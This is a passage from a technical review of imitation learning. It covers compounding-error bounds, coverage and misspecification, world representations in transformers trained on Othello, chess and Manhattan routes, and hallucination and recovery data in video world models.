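In their experiments, Foster and colleagues used trained networks as experts and cloned them with new networks of the same design, which ensured that the learner could represent the expert's policy (realizability). They scaled rewards so that the expert's average was at most 1 at every horizon.

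They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps on Walker2d, a simulated walking task, and on the Atari game BeamRider. For a given number of recordings, the loss stayed about the same on Walker2d and fell slightly on BeamRider as the horizon grew. They suggest that longer episodes helped because each one contains more examples.

In a third task, small transformers had to complete strings of three kinds of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order. The loss grew with the length of the string. The expert also became more complex, judging by the size of its weights, so the learner had a harder function to fit. In a simple driving game, both the loss and the size of the expert's weights grew only mildly. The bound allows for such growth through ln M, but weight size is an indirect measure of complexity and does not show that complexity caused all of the extra loss.

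### When no candidate matches the expert

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) drops realizability, the assumption that the model class contains the expert's policy. This assumption can fail when a small language model imitates a larger one, or when a policy lacks information that the expert used. Such a failure is called misspecification. The paper compares the model that minimizes log loss with the best model in the class, measuring both by the squared Hellinger distance to the expert's distribution of episodes.

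They found that the selected model's distance can be about T times the best model's, even with unlimited data. A matching upper bound has the factor T · ln(W)/δ, where W is the largest ratio of the expert's probability for an action to a candidate model's.

Suppose, for example, that we are choosing between two language models, and one prompt in 1,000 has a rare format. Model A answers every ordinary prompt correctly, but gives each correct token of a rare-format answer a probability of 1/100. Model B gives those tokens a probability of 1/2, but answers ordinary prompts correctly only a tenth of the time.

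| Length of answers | Average log loss of A | Average log loss of B | Log loss selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.46 | 2.37 | A |
| 1,000 tokens | 4.61 | 2.99 | B |

Model A is right on 99.9% of prompts at both lengths. But its loss on the rare format grows with every token, and beyond about 590 tokens that loss outweighs B's mistakes on everything else. Collecting more data from the same source would not change the choice.

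Rohatgi and colleagues show that the recordings contain enough information to avoid this. An existing statistical method, the ρ-estimator, compares two models on whole episodes using a score between −1 and 1, so no single recording can dominate. In the example, it selects A at both lengths. Its error is within a constant factor of the best model's at any horizon. But it must compare each candidate with its strongest competitor, which is impractical for a large network.

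They also proved that every method that adds up separate losses for each step incurs a factor of order T in the worst case. Their proof uses a class with separate rules for each step and a best model whose distance from the expert is only 2^(−T), so even T times that distance is negligible, as they acknowledge. The result rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that large amplification is common in language models.

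### When actions are continuous

A chess program can choose exactly the expert's move, but a robot will almost never reproduce an expert's steering angle to the last decimal. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that this difference matters for the theory. In their example, a learner uses N exact samples to estimate a function whose slope is at most 1. The typical error can be as small as 1/N, yet the prediction is exactly right with probability zero.

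The chance p of a disagreement is then 1, so Foster and colleagues' bound is too loose to be useful. Rounding the angles to a grid makes exact matches possible, but the rounding error may grow during the episode.

Simchowitz and colleagues proved that the growth can be exponential even in a very stable system, where the effect of any disturbance to the state or the controls shrinks exponentially with time. This stability holds both when the system is uncontrolled and when the expert controls it. The dynamics and the expert are smooth and deterministic, but the learner doesn't know the dynamics.

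Two cars illustrate why a stable expert is not enough. In both, a sideways deviation halves at each step if nobody steers. A positive steering input moves the first car right by that amount and the second car left by the same amount. Each car's expert steers by 0.55 times the deviation in the direction that reduces it, which shrinks the deviation to 0.05 times its previous size and moves it to the opposite side. If the first car's expert drives the second car, the deviation grows by a factor of 0.5 + 0.55 = 1.05 at each step, and by a factor of about 131 over 100 steps.

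In this example, a learner that can't tell the cars apart could simply not steer. The actual proof uses a more complicated pair of systems in which doing nothing fails to imitate the expert on its own recordings. The recordings do not reveal which system produced them, so any simple policy that imitates well makes one of the two systems unstable. In the worst case, the cost is at least of order

1.05^T · (achievable imitation error on the expert's states),

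up to a cap that depends on how smooth the learned policy is. A simple policy here is one that is smooth, looks only at the current state, and adds either no noise or the same noise everywhere. The theorem applies to every offline way of training such a policy, including offline reinforcement learning with known rewards.

More complicated policies can avoid this problem. In a simulation of the hard system, ordinary cloning with a squared-error loss produced large compounding errors. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from a random sample, did better, and executing four or eight actions at a time improved it further. Applying no control gave larger errors at first, but they did not accumulate, and it eventually did better than every learned policy.

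Simchowitz and colleagues proved that if the system may be unstable, the error of any offline method grows exponentially with the horizon in the worst case. They also proved that plain cloning works if the expert's demonstrations are sufficiently spread out, which is the purpose of injecting noise. In Foster and colleagues' Walker2d experiment, which used continuous actions, error did not grow with the horizon, so the worst case does not occur in every control task.

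### The assumptions side by side

The table leaves out constants and logarithms of T and N. M is the number of candidate policies.

| Source | Main assumptions | Extra cost or error |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | deterministic expert; error rate ε on its states | at most T²ε |
| Rajaraman and colleagues | S states; separate rule for each step | order ST²/N, with or without queries |
| Liu and colleagues, on DAgger | S states; expert answers queries; a mistake costs at most u | order uST/N |
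| Spencer and colleagues | unlimited data; expert outside the class; learner-to-expert state ratio at most C | at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε |
| Foster and colleagues | deterministic expert in the class; log loss; total reward from 0 to R | order R · ln(M)/N |
| Foster and colleagues | the same, but the expert may act at random | order R · √(ln(M)/N) in the worst case |
| Rohatgi and colleagues | expert outside the class; log loss; bounded probability ratios | squared distance up to order T times the best candidate's |
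| Simchowitz and colleagues | continuous actions; stable but unknown dynamics; simple learned policy | at least order 1.05^T times the imitation error in the worst case, up to a cap |

### Coverage of good answers

In research on language models, "coverage" can also mean a property of the trained model. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for the probability that a pretrained model assigns to good answers. This probability matters when a developer samples many answers and keeps the best one, or uses reinforcement learning to make good answers more frequent, because both methods need the model to produce a good answer occasionally.

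If a model answers a problem correctly with probability 0.01, 100 attempts include a correct answer 63% of the time. If the probability is one in a million, they include one only 0.01% of the time. The average log loss can hide this difference, as in the following comparison of two models.

| Probability of the correct answer | Average log loss | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
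| 0.1 on every problem | 2.3 | 10% | 99.5% |
| 0.999 on 90% of problems, e^(−20) on the rest | 2.0 | 90% | 90% |

The second model has the lower log loss, but giving it more attempts hardly helps. Chen, Huang and colleagues argue that next-token training still tends to produce good coverage. They also argue that coverage can improve faster than log loss as data increases, without the same dependence on answer length.

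State coverage, by contrast, depends only on the data and the states a policy visits. In the two-state road example, a model that picks its action by coin toss in the field gives the correct action a probability of 0.5, so it covers the correct action in a state missing from the expert's recordings.

### Episodes that begin somewhere else

Foster and colleagues' result comes closest to showing that narrow data is harmless, because it places no condition on states the expert never visits. But it relies on the learner matching the expert over whole episodes that start where the recorded ones did.

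If the starting states change, the chance of a disagreement can grow by at most a factor equal to the largest ratio of a starting state's new probability to its old one. If 1% of the recordings began in the field and every new episode begins there, the ratio is 100, and a p of 0.0005 can rise to at most 0.05. Bounding this ratio is a much weaker requirement than bounding d^π/μ at every step, because the match over whole episodes already covers the later steps.

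If no recording starts in the field or passes through it, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee no longer applies, however well the learner reproduces the recorded episodes. The same is true if wind or another driver forces the car into the field mid-episode.

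## Sequence models trained on expert and on random sequences, 2022 to 2026

Board games and street maps make it easy to test how a trained model acts in states that its training data never reaches. Their rules are known exactly, so a program can replace any move with another legal one and check everything the model does afterwards. Since 2022, several groups have run such tests on transformers (the type of network behind current language models) trained only on sequences of moves. Some sequences came from players trying to win or from shortest routes, and others from random legal moves.

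### Othello from tournaments and from random play

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of the discs, which a list of moves does not show.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the same 8-layer transformer on two sets of games. One set had about 112,000 tournament games, 80% of the 140,526 they had collected. The other had 20 million games of random legal moves, about 178 times as many.

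They then gave each model the opening moves of games it had not trained on and checked whether its most probable next move was legal. The error rate was 5.17% for the tournament model, 0.01% for the random-game model and 93.29% for an untrained network.

To rule out memorization, Li and colleagues removed every training game that began with one particular first move, a quarter of the game tree. A model trained on 20 million of the remaining games still had an error rate of only 0.02%. The test therefore included many move lists absent from training, but some board positions may have appeared in training, since different move orders can lead to the same board.

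### Same state, different histories

A model can do well on this kind of test without tracking the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a version of Connect-4 in which players drop disks into columns until the board is full. With seven columns that hold 1,000 disks each, a model that picks a column at random chooses a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

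Their two measures compare longer continuations. A smaller version of the game, with two columns, left and right, that hold two disks each, illustrates how they work.

Compression measures whether a model treats two histories alike when they end in the same state. "Left, right" and "right, left" both leave one disk in each column, so the same continuations are legal after both. If the model accepts a continuation after one history and rejects it after the other, it fails the test for that pair.

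Distinction measures whether a model tells different states apart. Either column is a legal next move after "left" alone or "right" alone, so checking one move ahead reveals no difference. But "left, left" is legal after "right" and illegal after "left", where it would put three disks in the left column. The other shortest continuations that are legal only after "right" are "left, right, left" and "right, left, left". Distinction recall is the share of these three continuations that the model accepts after "right" and rejects after "left". If it does this for two of the three, its recall is 0.67. Distinction precision is the share of the model's distinctions between the two histories that are real.

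A good score on one measure alone means little. For example, a model that picks columns at random treats all histories alike, so its compression score is perfect but its distinction recall is 0.

Neural networks give every continuation some positive probability, so Vafa and colleagues had to choose a threshold. In their main results, they count a continuation as accepted if the model gives each move a probability above 1%.

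### Routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the measures to Li and colleagues' Othello models and to new models trained on routes through Manhattan. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions between them. They made three sets of routes:

- shortest paths between the start and end points of real taxi rides;
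- noisy shortest paths, computed after adding random delays to the streets, with 50 different sets of delays;
- random walks, which start at a random intersection and take random legal turns.

All three Manhattan models pass the usual tests. Nearly 100% of their next turns are legal, and 97% of the shortest-path model's routes are the shortest. The new measures distinguish the models much more clearly.

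| Training data | Training sequences | Parameters | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest paths | 2.9 million | 89 million | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Manhattan, noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 1.5 billion | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Manhattan, random walks | 91 million | 1.5 billion | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, tournaments | 112,000 | about 25 million | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
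| Othello, random games | 20 million | about 25 million | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The models trained on random sequences did better in both domains, but they also had more data, and the random-walk model has 17 times as many parameters as the shortest-path model. The fairest comparison is between the random-walk model and the model trained on noisy shortest paths, because they are the same size. The noisy-path model processed more text in training, with five passes over 1.7 billion tokens compared with the random-walk model's single pass over 4.7 billion. It still scored far lower on every measure, but it also had only a third as many different routes.

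The scores also depend on the threshold. Lowering it from 1% to 0.01% raises compression to 0.79 for the random-walk model and 0.36 for the shortest-path model. A low threshold is arguably a fairer test of the shortest-path model, since a model trained on shortest paths should give a legal but roundabout turn a very low probability. Its distinction scores remain poor at every threshold that Vafa and colleagues tried.

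### The detour test

In the detour test, which doesn't need a threshold, the model produces a route or a game one move at a time. At each step, there is a fixed probability that a program replaces the model's move with a random legal one. On the map, the program allows a detour only if the destination can still be reached. The table gives the share of routes or games that remain legal to the end.

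| Training data | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Manhattan, noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Manhattan, random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Othello, tournaments | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Othello, random games | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The drop at 1% is worse than it looks, because most routes at that rate have no detour. Shortest paths in the held-out data average about 39 steps, so about 68% would have none. The model completed 69% legally, about what one would expect if it failed on almost every route with a detour. An Othello game has up to 60 moves, so about 55% of full games would have no detour, and the tournament model completed 66% legally. By this estimate, only about a quarter of the games with a detour stayed legal.

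The random-walk model, by contrast, completed 97% of its routes when random moves replaced half of its own, and 74% when they replaced three quarters. Replacing moves with the legal move to which the model assigned the lowest probability gave similar results, except that the random-walk model's success rate fell to 51% at the highest replacement rate.

The tournament model had a 5.17% error rate in Li and colleagues' test but a perfect score in the detour test when there were no detours. If errors at that rate were independent, only about 4% of 60-move games would be legal throughout. The earlier moves came from human games in Li and colleagues' test, whereas the model chose them itself in the detour test, so it may never have reached the positions in which it makes mistakes.

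The map models also made more errors when Vafa and colleagues drew starting points and destinations at random from all intersections, instead of using pairs like those in training. The share of legal routes fell from over 95% to 75% for the model trained on shortest paths, 65% for the one trained on noisy shortest paths and 80% for the one trained on random walks. The random-walk model was much less reliable on unfamiliar trips than one would expect from its detour scores.

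### Chess with equal numbers of games

The two Othello models trained on different kinds and different numbers of games. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, made it possible to partly separate these two factors. They trained chess models of identical size on six sets of games. Three sets contained random legal moves. The other three were one each of high-quality games from the Millionbase database, games by the chess engine Stockfish against engines of varying strength, and games between people on Lichess, not all of whom are experts.

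In the simplest test, a model trained with ordinary next-token prediction plays black and always makes its most probable move. Its opponent plays white and makes random legal moves. Each game continues from one of 1,000 10-move openings taken from the model's training set. The model fails if it makes an illegal move or predicts the end of the game at the wrong time.

| Training games | Games failed | Average moves after the opening | Failures per 100 moves |
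|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 95.4% | 79 | 1.2 |
| 500,000 from Millionbase | 82.3% | 65 | 1.3 |
| 2 million random | 85.4% | 93 | 0.9 |
| 10 million random | 67.3% | 107 | 0.6 |
| 8 million from Stockfish | 14.9% | 52 | 0.3 |
| 16 million from Lichess | 10.7% | 50 | 0.2 |

With 500,000 games each, the model trained on random games failed more often per game, but its games were longer. The last column, calculated from the two before it, adjusts for length and shows almost no difference between the models. Both models made illegal moves at nearly the same rate, about 3.6%, on unseen games of the kind they were trained on. Random games therefore had no clear advantage when the numbers were equal. They did have one in the Othello results, but there they also far outnumbered the expert games.

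With more data, the models trained on purposeful games did much better against the random opponent than the model trained on 10 million random games. The amount of data does not obviously explain this, since the largest random set contains 0.97 billion moves, compared with 0.64 billion in the Stockfish set and 1.14 billion in the Lichess set. When Balogh and Jelasity repeated the experiment with a different transformer design, the failure rates were 70.3% for the 10 million random games, 30.3% for Stockfish and 22.9% for Lichess.

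#### What counts as a failure

The Stockfish and Lichess models did not necessarily learn the rules better than the random-game model. Balogh and Jelasity attribute 9.3 percentage points of the large random-game model's failures to illegal moves and 16.4 to wrongly predicted endings, together only 26 of the 67 points. Many of the rest may come from games that passed 150 moves, the limit for every training set, because many models became extremely unreliable beyond that length. Games against the random-game model last about twice as long, so they reach the limit more often.

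If we count only the illegal moves in that breakdown as failures, the random-game model fails in 9.3% of games, the Stockfish model in 12.1% and the Lichess model in 4.9%. Per move, the random-game model is then about as reliable as the Lichess model and more reliable than the Stockfish model.

Wrong endings can also reflect the training data. About 70% of the Lichess games end before the rules require it, usually because a player resigns after a blunder. When the Lichess model chose the moves for both sides, with a program correcting white's illegal moves, it wrongly predicted an ending in 21.2% of games and made an illegal move in 3.0%.

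Balogh and Jelasity also trained models to predict all the legal moves in each recorded position instead of the one the player chose. The training targets give equal probability to every piece that can move, and then to every square the selected piece can move to, so they do not contain the players' preferences. With the Lichess games, this increased the average length of play against the random opponent from 50 moves to 132. But 91.4% of games still ended in failure, and models trained this way on large sets were especially prone to break down after 150 moves.

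#### Unfamiliar openings

The openings in these tests came from the training games, so Balogh and Jelasity tested the Lichess model again from openings made of random legal moves. They used the random opponent and a stronger one, which looks for the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply.

| Opening | Failures against the random opponent | Failures against the stronger opponent |
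|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from training games | 10.7% | about 38% |
| 20 random moves | 24.4% | 66.7% |
| 40 random moves | 36.0% | 78.5% |
| 60 random moves | 49.5% | 86.4% |

The failure rate against the random opponent more than doubled after 20 random opening moves and was nearly five times as high after 60. It was still below the large random-game model's 67.3%, which was measured from openings in that model's training set. Balogh and Jelasity report results from unfamiliar openings only for Lichess models, so their paper doesn't show whether random-game models lose less when play starts from unfamiliar openings.

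None of the 24 models, trained on six sets of games with four methods each, always played legally. For most models, at least one type of opponent forced a failure in nearly every game. These included models whose most probable move was legal more than 99.7% of the time in ordinary test games.

### Boards and maps inside the networks

Li and colleagues also trained a small second network, called a probe, to predict the hidden state of the Othello board from the transformer's internal activity. In the best layer, the probe misclassified 1.7% of the squares for the model trained on random games and 9.4% for the one trained on tournament games, compared with about 25% for an untrained transformer.

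They then edited the transformer's internal activity so that the probe read a different colour on one square, and the predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. This worked even for boards that no legal game can produce, where the edit reduced the average number of wrong predictions from 2.59 to 0.06. In these experiments, the transformer was using its internal representation of the board to predict moves.

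Balogh and Jelasity found a much weaker connection in chess, but they used simpler probes applied only to the last layer, so the two results are not directly comparable. One of their opponents chose moves to make the board decoded by the probe as inaccurate as possible. Only 19% of the Lichess model's illegal moves against this opponent would have been legal on the decoded board, so board errors measured by the probe cannot explain most of those moves.

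Researchers similarly disagree about the Manhattan models. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's routes, and some of its streets ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. As a check, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors, and the map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model's implicit map was incoherent.

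*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports the opposite, based on an examination of the random-walk model's internal workings, which contained a very accurate map of Manhattan. A model with a good map can still give bad directions if it tracks its position incorrectly or misapplies the map, and reconstructing a map from its output can't separate these causes. The finding does not establish that the shortest-path model also has an accurate map, since it concerns only the random-walk model.

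The training method also affects how well a model handles detours. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) compared four methods on Vafa and colleagues' random walks. One of them, next-latent prediction, trains the network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next direction. It gave the most robust routes between unfamiliar pairs of places when random detours replaced 75% of the moves. All four models trained on the same walks, so differences in state coverage cannot explain its advantage.

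## Coverage gaps in video world models, 2026

A video world model is a dynamics model that takes recent frames and an action and generates the next frame. Its mistakes can be hard to notice, because the video may stay sharp and plausible while showing events that the action would not have caused. Researchers call this hallucination, as they do for false statements by language models. There are no rules to check a predicted frame against, as there are for a chess move, so a program can only compare it with the frame that really follows. Simulators make this possible because they can run the same actions and show the true outcome.

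Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, conclude that hallucination is "inherently a data coverage issue". Their dataset, MMBench2, has 65,600 episodes (427 hours of video) from 210 simulated control tasks, including robot arms, walking, mazes and Atari games. It includes the action and reward at every step. The actions come from experts, experts with noise added, random choices and people at a keyboard. Many episodes switch between these sources partway through, so the recordings include recoveries. Hansen and Wang trained on 200 of the tasks and held out the other ten.

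The model has 350 million parameters and follows the Dreamer 4 design. Its tokenizer compresses each frame into a code of 4,096 numbers and turns codes back into frames. The other part predicts the next code from earlier codes and actions, starting from random noise and removing it in several steps.

### Three failures and three warning signals

Hansen and Wang distinguish three kinds of hallucination:

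- In perceptual hallucination, the tokenizer misrepresents a frame before any prediction starts. Given an unfamiliar maze, it may put the player in the right place but draw the walls of a maze from the training data.
- In action-marginalized hallucination, the prediction hardly depends on the action. The test is to shuffle the actions between examples. If the error rises by less than 10%, the model is ignoring them.
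- In scene-diverging hallucination, a longer prediction comes to include impossible events, such as a Pong ball jumping back into play after a point.

They also propose three warning signals, which the model can compute without knowing the true next frame:

- The round-trip residual is ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖, where ẑ is the predicted code. It measures how much the code changes when the tokenizer turns it into a picture and encodes that picture again.
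- Flow instability is how much the model's estimate of the finished code changes from one noise-removal step to the next, averaged over the second half of the steps.
- Inter-seed variance is how much the predicted code varies when the model repeats the prediction from different random noise.

All three signals rise when a lot is moving in the scene, so Hansen and Wang divide them by m, the typical change in the code per step.

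To measure the true error, they compared predicted videos with the simulator's frames using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), where a 10-decibel increase means a tenth of the mean squared error. They then subtracted the PSNR of a baseline that repeats the last known frame. On about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with this difference, so predictions tended to be worse when the signals were higher.

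The choice of baseline may account for part of this correlation. Suppose the model's mean squared error is 0.001 in both a busy scene and a nearly still one. Repeating the last frame might give an error of 0.01 in the busy scene, so the model's gain is 10 decibels. Repeating the last frame in the nearly still scene might give an error of 0.0005, so the gain is −3 decibels and the scene counts as divergent, although the model is equally accurate in both. Dividing by m also raises the signals in still scenes.

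Hansen and Wang's comparison suggests that motion matters a lot. The table shows how well different quantities identify failures on the 200 training tasks. The score (AUROC) is the probability that a failing case ranks above a sound one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Predictor | Ignored actions | Divergent scenes |
|---|---|---|
| round-trip residual, divided by m | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| flow instability, divided by m | 0.87 | 0.94 |
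| inter-seed variance, divided by m | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| m alone | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| flow instability, not divided | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| distance to nearest neighbours | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| number of frames | 0.60 | 0.53 |

Motion alone identifies divergent scenes about as well as the three signals. The signals have a clearer advantage over motion in identifying ignored actions. The measures in the last two rows come closest to measuring coverage directly, but they predict divergence worst.

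### Does better coverage prevent hallucination?

Some of the evidence for the coverage explanation is correlational. In four tasks, Hansen and Wang mapped where the recordings were sparse and found higher round-trip residuals there. But the residual is only a predictor of error, and states at the edge of the data may be harder to predict for other reasons, such as collisions.

Stronger evidence comes from changing how the training data is sampled. Every training task has 260 episodes, but an episode lasts from 25 to 1,000 steps. Ordinary training samples frames evenly, so it draws on the longest tasks 40 times as often as the shortest. Hansen and Wang trained both parts of the model for another 30,000 training steps each, sampling evenly across tasks instead. The average gain over the baseline rose by 0.88 decibels, and the model became more sensitive to actions.

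Some of that improvement could come from the extra training, since they report no run that continued with ordinary sampling for both parts. However, two of their runs differ only in how they sampled data for the dynamics part, and the 0.46-decibel difference between those runs is due to even sampling.

This experiment does not isolate state coverage. Sampling tasks evenly changes how much training each task gets, but it adds no new states and leaves the relative frequency of states within each task unchanged. If a policy visits states that the recordings lack, the ratio d^π/μ is infinite with or without even sampling. The evaluation averages over tasks, so extra training on short tasks could raise the score even if the recordings already covered their states well. A more direct test would remove one region of a single task from the data, keep the number of frames the same, and check whether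 errors appear in that region.

Hansen and Wang's fine-tuning experiment comes closer. They collected 50 episodes for each of the ten unseen tasks and ten familiar ones, and varied how actions were chosen. One method used a curiosity-driven planner, which searched for actions where the model's round-trip residual would be high, then executed them in the simulator. The results below are for the unseen tasks. The planning score runs from 0 to 1, and random actions score 0.118.

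| Source of the 50 episodes | Gain over repeating the last frame (dB) | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| no fine-tuning | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| no action | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| curiosity | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| expert | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| human play | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| all sources combined | +4.0 | 0.390 |

Most of the improvement in the predicted video depends on retraining the tokenizer. When Hansen and Wang kept it fixed and trained only the dynamics part on the random episodes, the gain stayed at −11.3. Their tokenizer's PSNR fell from 38.3 on familiar tasks to 17.3 on unseen ones, while a public tokenizer trained on far more video scored about 36.5 on both. These results support the view that poor coverage causes perceptual hallucination, though the training data here lacked whole kinds of images, not just particular states of a familiar task.

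The best evidence that state coverage matters comes from testing the fine-tuned models on different recordings of the same unseen tasks. On recordings of human play, the model trained on human play gained 5.6 decibels and the one trained on expert episodes gained 3.0. On expert recordings, the expert-trained model gained 2.6 decibels and the other gained 2.2. The tasks and the number of episodes were the same, so the difference comes from which states and actions the data contained.

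The planning scores are harder to interpret, partly because there were only three test episodes per task. Fine-tuning on random actions or no action made the video much more accurate but made planning worse. The planner starts its search from actions suggested by a cloned policy, so poor data may have hurt planning through that policy. On the familiar tasks, all sources combined scored 0.308 and human play alone scored 0.384, but the difference may be noise.

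These experiments show that suitable data can prevent many hallucinations. They do not establish that hallucination is inherently a matter of coverage, because Hansen and Wang used one model size and one basic design, and did not test how much a different model would help with the same data. They also tested only simulated tasks.

### Finding and correcting impossible predictions

A detector can instead estimate whether a predicted state is possible. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) calls a prediction hallucinated if the true dynamics give it negligible probability. The predicted state may be one that no action could produce, such as a player inside a wall, or one that only a different action could produce.

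MEND is a separate network that checks the predictions of a fixed world model, which represents each image as codes for 196 patches. To train MEND, Alrasheed and colleagues added random noise to the codes of real next frames. The network learned which way to move each code to remove the noise, given the current frame. The total size of the change MEND suggests for a new prediction indicates whether the prediction is wrong, and the size for each patch indicates where. Moving the codes a little in the suggested direction corrects the prediction.

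In two simulated navigation tasks, Wall and PointMaze, MEND detected bad predictions with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.69. Correcting single predictions reduced their error by 6.4% and 3.0%. When MEND corrected every step of longer predictions on Wall, the reduction shrank from 8.2% at the first step to 3.5% at the ninth.

These detection scores depend on a loose definition of failure, since Alrasheed and colleagues labelled the worse half of all predictions as hallucinated. MEND also does not use the action. If the player turns left and the model shows an ordinary right turn, the result is a possible state, so MEND is unlikely to flag it. Versions of the network that received the action did no better. MEND may also have its own coverage problem, because it learned what valid states look like from about 500 recorded episodes and could misclassify a possible but unrecorded state as impossible.

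### Recovery data from a world model

A world model could generate examples of recovery without the expert that DAgger relies on, but it is least reliable in the states where the learner needs those examples. On the two-state road, a model trained only on the expert's recordings might never generate data that shows the field or how to leave it. The world model has to learn about these states from a source other than the demonstrations.

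Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WM-DAgger*, started with a model that had already trained on internet video. They fine-tuned it on demonstrations and on five minutes of play data per task, in which a person moved a handheld gripper around and touched things without a goal. They then generated recoveries for a robot arm with a camera on its hand:

1. Pick a moment in a demonstration.
2. Plan a short movement away from that position and straight back.
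3. Use the world model to generate what the camera would show along the way.
4. Discard the outward half and train the policy on the return.

As with Pomerleau's shifted images, the correct action comes from geometry. Yu and colleagues used only deviations whose return movement was within 60 degrees of the expert's next movement. Without this rule, the robot moved in arbitrary directions and never completed the task.

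They also filtered out hallucinations by comparing the last generated frame with the real one, which should match because the camera ends the return where it started. They discarded episodes with below-average similarity. This catches objects that change shape or position for no reason, but it can miss other errors. If the hand would have knocked a bag over on the way out and the model leaves the bag standing, the last frame still matches. If the model correctly shows the bag falling, the episode may fail the check. The filter therefore works best for deviations that do not disturb anything.

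Success rates were measured on a physical robot with 20 demonstrations. DMD is an earlier method that generates single images instead of video.

| Task | Behaviour cloning | DMD | WM-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| pushing a soft bag | 30.0% | 56.7% | 96.7% |
| inserting a ballot | 13.3% | 26.7% | 73.3% |
| folding a towel | 0.0% | 10.0% | 46.7% |

With one demonstration of pushing the bag, WM-DAgger succeeded in 73.3% of trials and cloning in 6.7%. With 20 demonstrations, leaving out the play data lowered WM-DAgger's success rate to 83.3%, so most of its advantage over cloning did not depend on play data. Removing the filter lowered the rate more, but the paper reports it as 66.7% in one place and 46.7% in another.

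*A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (Jain, Mohta and colleagues, 2025) avoids the circularity by letting the learner act and make real mistakes. Half of the world model's training data comes from demonstrations and half from the learner's own episodes, the kind of mixture that Ross and Bagnell's 2012 theorem supports. A second model scores how closely a state resembles the expert's. At each step, a cloned policy proposes eight actions, and a planner tries variations of them in the world model and carries out the first action of the best plan. The policy periodically trains on the planner's choices in recently visited states, which is DAgger with the planner as the expert.

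SAILOR outperformed policies cloned from the same demonstrations on 12 simulated tasks. On three of them, cloning still did worse when given up to 200 demonstrations, about five to ten times as many as SAILOR used. But SAILOR needed 100,000 to 500,000 steps of practice, while cloning needed none. A method that practised without a world model did worse than SAILOR even with five times as many steps, so practice alone does not explain the result.

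### Data needs of planning and imitation

A world model may also reduce the number of demonstrations needed when a robot has many tasks. *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) compares two learners that each get K episodes to prepare for n tasks. The tasks share the same states, actions and dynamics but have different rewards. The imitator observes expert actions but no rewards. The planner explores freely without expert actions and fits a dynamics model. This model helps with every task, while an expert action helps only with the task it came from.

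With S states, the imitator's average loss in the worst case is at least of order

min(T, T · S · n / K).

The planner's loss shrinks as 1/√K on every task, however many tasks there are. With A actions and an acceptable loss of ε, its guarantee beats the imitator's worst case only when the number of tasks, n, exceeds roughly T⁴ · S · A / ε. For T = 10, S = 100, A = 4 and ε = 1, this threshold is 4 million tasks, ignoring constants and logarithms. In practice, the planner may outperform the imitator with far fewer tasks, but the theorem does not guarantee it. For a single task, imitation usually needs less data.

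The comparison also assumes that the planner has the rewards or a way to judge success on a new task. If it has to learn each reward separately, it loses its advantage. The planner also chooses how it explores, which matters more for coverage, so the theorem does not show that a world model trained on fixed expert recordings would need less data than cloning.

In the experiments, a vision-language model proposes movements for the robot, examines the world model's predicted video, and corrects problems such as collisions. The planner then compares the predicted results of several nearby movements. The table lists success rates for this planner, the same planner without a world model, and π0.5, a large robot policy trained by imitation.

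| Test | π0.5 | No world model | World Action Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| two familiar tasks in a row | 9.6% | 42.0% | 72.0% |
| objects in new places | 1.7% | 37.7% | 82.0% |
| new tasks in simulation | 10.0% | 40.0% | 78.0% |
| new tasks on a real robot | 0.0% | 10.0% | 65.0% |

The difference between the last two columns is the world model's contribution. Besides clean demonstrations, the world model trained on 50 exploratory episodes for the new simulated tasks and, for the real robot, ten failed attempts to put a can in a basket. π0.5 also trained on the 50 exploratory episodes, but recorded mistakes are more useful to a dynamics model than to a cloned policy.

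## Does coverage theory explain brittle world representations?

Coverage theory applies to a game-playing or route-finding sequence model if we treat the model as a policy whose state is the tokens so far and whose action is the next token. The players or route planners that produced the training sequences are the expert, and next-token training is behaviour cloning with log loss. If we assign a cost of 1 to each illegal move and 0 to each legal one, the expert's cost is zero.

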